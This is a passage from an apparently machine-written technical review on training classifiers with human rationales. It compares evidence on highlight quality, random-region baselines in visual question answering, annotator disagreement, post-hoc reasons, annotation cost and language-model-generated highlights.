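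A rationale can also steer the model away from a shortcut that had raised its score. Suppose 80% of the sentences containing "employers" are arguments, both in the training data and in a test on the same topics. A classifier that learns to ignore the word loses a useful clue on that test, but it loses nothing on sentences about school uniforms, where the word hardly appears. The same highlights can therefore lower the score on familiar topics and raise it on unfamiliar ones.

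Results from six datasets do not establish that sufficiency can predict which highlights are worth collecting. A small drop in the correct label's probability when the classifier sees only the highlighted words should mean that they contain most of the evidence. But the correlation between this drop and the benefit of guidance was −0.49 for BERT, which is not significant with so few datasets, and weak or absent for the other models.

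On individual texts the pattern was sometimes reversed, and classifiers were more often right on texts with a large drop. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the measure mainly reflects how the highlighted words interact with the surrounding text. Some of this reversal follows from arithmetic, though, because a drop of more than 0.5 is possible only if the correct label had a probability above 0.5 on the full text. In a two-class task, that means the classifier got it right.

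### When an explanation adds information

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, built an artificial task to find out what an explanation has to contribute. Each input is a list of 20 numbers. The first is a code, and each code has two hidden pairs of numbers. For code 962, the pairs are (80, 40) and (17, 27). The second number, a 1 or a 2, indicates which pair matters. If it is 1, the label depends on whether 80 appears more often than 40. The explanation for each example lists the code and its two pairs.

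For each new input, one system retrieves explanations of earlier examples that seem relevant and gives them to RoBERTa along with the input. It never uses the input's own explanation, which wouldn't exist for a new case. With 500 codes and 5,000 training examples, accuracy was below 65% without explanations and above 98% with them. Training on ten times as many examples without explanations raised accuracy only to 87%.

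The explanations were unnecessary when there were only a few codes, each with hundreds or thousands of examples. RoBERTa inferred the hidden pairs from the labels and did as well as when the researchers supplied them. An explanation therefore helps if it contains something the model hasn't already learned and can't easily infer from the data. For a modern language model, a fraud analyst's remark about a particular customer could qualify, but a film reviewer's highlight on "superb" probably wouldn't.

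The system also has to find the right explanation. When Hase and Bansal removed the code from the inputs, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%, because nothing linked an input to the explanations that applied to it. Similarly, a note about a long-held card helps only if the system can identify which later payments the note concerns.

They also tested the effect of shortcuts by comparing training data in which the two pairs were unrelated with data in which both pairs always pointed to the same label. The explanations were identical. Accuracy on new examples was above 99% with unrelated pairs but about 75% with matching pairs, roughly what a model would score by using both pairs indiscriminately. When the pairs matched, comparing the wrong pair always gave the right answer in training, so RoBERTa could no longer learn from the labels how to read the explanations.

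This result is awkward because a reason is supposed to help choose between tied rules. A gradient penalty avoids the problem because the programmer decides beforehand that a marked feature should have a small gradient. Written explanations, however, require a model that can already interpret the words. Hase and Bansal expected better language models to need fewer explanations, because they start with more knowledge, but to make better use of explanations that add new information.

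Retrieving explanations did not significantly improve results in any of nine comparisons on three real datasets. One dataset was e-SNLI, which has human explanations for sentence pairs. The other two, about relations between people, organisations and things, had only 169 and 203 explanations. On one of these, increasing the training set from 5,000 to 10,000 examples without explanations raised accuracy by a significant 1.3 percentage points.

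### Which highlights are worth following

Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) studied the highlights themselves in *What to Learn, and How*, using MultiRC, a dataset in which the classifier reads a passage and decides whether a proposed answer to a question is true. BERT was right 68% of the time with the whole passage and 74% with only the sentences people had highlighted, evidently because some of the omitted text had been misleading it.

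The researchers then randomly removed words from the highlights or added irrelevant ones. Removing words did much more harm than adding the same number, and the advantage over the full passage disappeared once about 40% of the highlighted words were gone. On two other datasets, e-SNLI and the fact-checking collection FEVER, removing just 10% eliminated the advantage.

Some highlights were harmful from the start. For about a quarter of the MultiRC examples, BERT gave the wrong answer when it saw only the highlighted text. It would have answered 27% of these correctly from the full passage. In one FEVER example, the annotator didn't highlight the sentence naming a film company's real owner, which makes it harder to see that Warner Bros. doesn't own the company.

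When this kind of model is trained on highlights, usually one network selects words and another predicts the label from those words alone. Carton and colleagues changed this method by penalising a missed highlight more than an unnecessary one, selecting whole sentences where possible, and tagging the selected words instead of hiding the rest. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Labels only | Usual training on highlights | Best modified version |
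| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 67.0 | 71.2 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 87.8 | 90.1 |

The usual method did worse than labels alone on two of the three datasets, and the modified version's gain on e-SNLI was not significant. Each figure in the last column is the best of 72 versions (36 for e-SNLI), which makes the improvements look somewhat larger than a developer should expect.

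Ignoring the harmful highlights during training made no difference on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on the other two datasets, possibly because it left fewer highlights to learn from.

In e-SNLI, the pattern of the highlights can also reveal the label, because annotators received different highlighting instructions for different labels. After training on highlighted text, BERT reached almost 100% accuracy from the highlights alone. That accuracy is a poor measure of the evidence's value, and a new sentence pair would not come with highlights anyway.

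### Random highlights can work as well as human ones

When a model improves after training on people's highlights, the improvement may not come from the highlights themselves. The best-known demonstration comes from visual question answering, where a model answers questions about photographs. Such models often guess from the question alone. If most training questions beginning "What sport" have the answer "tennis", a model can answer "tennis" without using the picture. The VQA-CP dataset exposes this guessing by making the answers' frequencies different in the training and test questions.

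Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this test by eight to ten percentage points. Both use human attention maps or written explanations to identify the relevant regions of each picture, then train the model to be more sensitive to them. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with the wrong regions. In one version they reversed the human scores, so that the least relevant regions counted most. In others they used random scores, either fixed throughout training or redrawn on each pass through the data. The figures are percentages.

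| Regions used in training | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Relevant, from people | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| Random, changing | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 |

Training on the wrong regions instead of the relevant ones made no significant difference to test accuracy. The two kinds of model were also either both right or both wrong on about nine in ten questions.

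Every version fitted the training data less well than the original model, and Shrestha and colleagues argue that this disruption made the models lose what they had learned about which answers were common. To test this, they dropped the regions and added a loss that pushes the score of every answer, correct or not, towards zero. With this loss applied to just 1% of the training data, the model scored 48.9% on the test. On an ordinary dataset, where the common answers are the same in training and test, HINT and SCR lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

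Models trained on the human regions based correct answers on a relevant part of the picture more often than models trained on the wrong regions did. But for 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's, the most influential region was not among the three most relevant.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) partly defends these methods, arguing that many training and test examples lack the visual information needed to answer the question, which hides whatever benefit the right regions could bring. In one dataset, a common way of matching people's regions to detected objects marked 5.4 objects per question as relevant, when only 2.6 really were. If more than half the marked objects are irrelevant, it is less surprising that random ones do as well. Cleaner highlights might beat random ones, but the original results still aren't evidence that they do.

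### What a convincing study would compare

The same doubt applies to most reports of better accuracy after rationale training, including BERT's 14% gain on new topics, because Kamp and colleagues did not test random highlights. Several comparisons would help to settle it:

1. **Random highlights.** They should cover as much of each input as the human ones do, in similarly sized pieces. For written reasons, the equivalent is a reason taken from another example with the same label.
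2. **A well-tuned classifier without rationales.** It should have the same search for good settings, including weight decay and other general ways to prevent overfitting.
3. **Two kinds of test data.** The shortcut should still work in one and fail in the other.
4. **Repeated runs.** Differences of one or two points often disappear when the random seed changes.
5. **More labels for the same money.** Annotators could have spent the extra time labelling new examples.

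Two experiments described earlier pass the first of these tests, at least in part, because the content of the rationale clearly mattered in both. When Rao and colleagues reversed their boxes on the bird photographs, the classifier moved towards the background instead of the bird. Ludan and colleagues found that swapped reasons produced only about a quarter of the benefit of the proper ones.

Shrestha and colleagues also recommend reporting training accuracy, reasoning that a model using the right evidence should not lose much of it. A drop is a reasonable warning sign, but it can mislead because giving up a shortcut can also lower training accuracy, as it did with CAIPI's clothing images. The comparison with random highlights is stronger evidence.

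### When reviewers mark different evidence

All of these methods need a single target for each example, but reviewers often disagree about what belongs in it. HateXplain has several annotators per post, so Kamp and colleagues tried combining their highlights by keeping every word that any annotator had marked and, separately, by keeping only the words that all of them had marked. The gains in the table are relative to training on labels alone.

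| Model | Gain, marked by anyone | Gain, marked by everyone | Final F1, anyone | Final F1, everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | +1% | −1% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| ModernBERT | +22% | +14% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Pythia | +7% | +3% | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| GPT-Neo | +2% | +2% | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The gains were mostly larger with the inclusive version, and Kamp and colleagues conclude that disputed words are worth keeping. The final scores support this less well than the gains do. The labels-only models never saw the highlights, so they should have scored about the same in both versions, but three of the four happened to score lower in the inclusive one. Labels-only ModernBERT scored 0.50 there and 0.55 in the strict version. Part of the larger gain therefore comes from a lower baseline. Carton and colleagues' finding that missing words do more damage than extra ones better supports the inclusive rule,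 although it comes from a different kind of task.

The target can also preserve disagreement between annotators, so that a word marked by one annotator in three has a target value of one third. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) retrains two earlier hate-speech methods with these graded targets as well as all-or-nothing ones.

Disagreement between annotators matters more if it depends on their social group. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, recruited 744 people in six groups, defined by age (younger or older) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or white). Participants labelled film reviews, customer reviews or common-sense questions and marked the words that supported their choice. The researchers then kept only the examples where all six groups had chosen the same label, so any remaining difference was in the reasons. Younger Black annotators tended to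 agree least with the other groups, particularly on the reviews.

They compared these highlights with the attribution scores of 16 language models. On the reviews, the models generally matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, except among white annotators of film reviews. Agreement was low for every group, with an average token F1 of 0.29, and the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged about 0.05. Larger models were more accurate but usually matched people's highlights less well. On the common-sense questions, agreement did not differ much between groups.

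These models had trained on labels alone, not on one group's reasons. But the study suggests that rationale training could widen such a gap if a developer collects highlights from one group. Jakobsen and colleagues also found that how well a model predicted a group's labels did not indicate how well it matched that group's reasons, so an ordinary accuracy check would miss the problem.

### Modelling each annotator separately

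A developer could instead give each annotator a separate target. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) uses about 500 sentence pairs that four people had labelled and explained. In one pair, the first sentence credits investment in information technology with most of a rise in productivity, and the second credits the financial sector. One annotator argued both that the sentences contradict each other, because the text names technology and not finance, and that they are neutral, because nobody can tell whether one sector includes the other. Both explanations are reasonable, and a single label would lose one of them.

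One classifier takes a learned code for the annotator and details such as age and education, and predicts that person's labels. A second model then writes an explanation in that person's style. The reported macro F1 for the labels is 93.9, compared with 70.5 for an earlier classifier without explanations.

This is weak evidence that explanations improve predictions. The test set had 50 sentence pairs, annotated by the same four people, and the researchers did not test for statistical significance. More importantly, the explanation model was trained only after the classifier had finished training and did not change it, so the explanations had no obvious way to make the labels more accurate. Other differences from the earlier classifier may account for much of the gain.

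Some of the disagreement in the dataset was error rather than a difference in point of view. In a second round, the annotators judged whether each explanation supported its label, and agreement rose substantially once they removed the labels whose explanations did not support them. A system that learns each annotator's reasons will therefore also learn that annotator's mistakes.

### Reasons that people give afterwards

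A reason that everyone accepts may still not be what led the reviewer to the label. According to Jakobsen and colleagues, researchers who build rationale datasets usually show annotators the correct label and ask them to justify it. The resulting highlights can't show how the annotators would have decided on their own. Working reviewers make the decision themselves, but an experienced fraud analyst may recognise a suspicious payment at a glance and then write down whichever sign is easiest to name.

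A reason that a reviewer composes after the decision is still useful for training if it is right about the case. It does damage when the reviewer relied on something else. If a moderator removed a comment because of its sarcastic tone but highlighted only the name of a group, training could teach the classifier to react to the name and ignore the tone. If the reviewer acted on a prejudice, a respectable reason would hide it from anyone who checked the data.

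Hartmann and Sonntag add that human explanations are often incomplete and subjective, and that annotators get impatient. Having a second reviewer independently explain a small sample would catch some of these problems, though both reviewers can habitually leave out the same things.

### The price of a reason

Zaidan and colleagues' annotators took about 1.6 to 4.5 times as long to label and highlight a review as to just label it. Developers need to know whether training on explained examples works better than training on the larger set of labels that annotators could produce in the same time.

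Explanations were clearly worth collecting in Hase and Bansal's artificial task, where 5,000 explained examples beat 50,000 unexplained ones. That result would justify spending ten times as long on each example. BabbleLabble's 30 explanations were similarly worthwhile on its marriage task. On the established datasets that Hase and Bansal tested, collecting more labels was a better use of annotators' time. The benefit depends mostly on how much an explanation adds to what the model could learn by itself, so an amount of annotation time that is reasonable for a hospital's asthma patients may be far too much for film reviews.

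The comparison changes again for a team that already records reasons. Moderators who have to cite a policy for every removal have already done most of the work, and the team only has to convert their records into a form that a training method can use.

Evidence for choosing between types of rationale is limited. Hartmann and Sonntag suspected that writing an explanation takes longer than highlighting, but found no study that timed both. They also found almost no direct comparisons of training methods. In one, by Pruthi and colleagues, penalising the model's attribution scores worked slightly better than training it to predict the highlights as a separate task, and needed fewer examples. In another, highlights and written explanations gave similar results. That test used e-SNLI, whose annotators had to reuse highlighted words in their sentences, so the two forms contained much of the same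 information.

### Highlights written by language models

A language model can mark evidence much faster than a person can. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, describes a way to check the results against human highlights before relying on them:

1. Several language models highlighted HateXplain posts, and Mihaila compared their choices with the human ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best.
2. For each of two new tasks, people highlighted 30 examples, which served as a guide for writing the instructions.
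3. Mihaila tried seven versions of the instructions and kept the one that best matched human highlights.
4. The model then labelled and highlighted the training data. Mihaila discarded every example where its label was wrong.

The model's highlights matched people's with an F1 of 0.88 on ungrammatical sentences and 0.66 on film reviews. In the film reviews, the model found 77% of the words people had marked, but only 58% of the words it highlighted were among them. Carton and colleagues' results suggest that highlighting extra words is less harmful than missing words, although the model also missed 23% of the words people had marked.

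The price of using the model to make highlights limited the film-review set to about 6,000 examples. Discarding wrongly labelled examples has a less obvious drawback, because they are likely to include the cases that contradict a shortcut.

Mihaila used machine-made highlights to train a small separate network that explains BERT's predictions, and left BERT unchanged. After training on highlighted film reviews and ungrammatical sentences, this network matched people's highlights on hate speech better than 13 existing methods did (an F1 of 0.47, compared with 0.40 for the best of them). The machine's highlights therefore captured something general about what people mark. Mihaila didn't test whether these highlights would make a classifier more accurate, as GPT-3's written explanations did in Ludan and colleagues' study.

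Some methods use both human highlights and software-generated targets. *X-MuTeST* (2026) first trains a hate-speech classifier's attention on the highlights, then switches to the generated targets, usually the five highest-scoring words in a post. If those targets depend partly on the classifier's own predictions, they may preserve a shortcut that survived the first stage.
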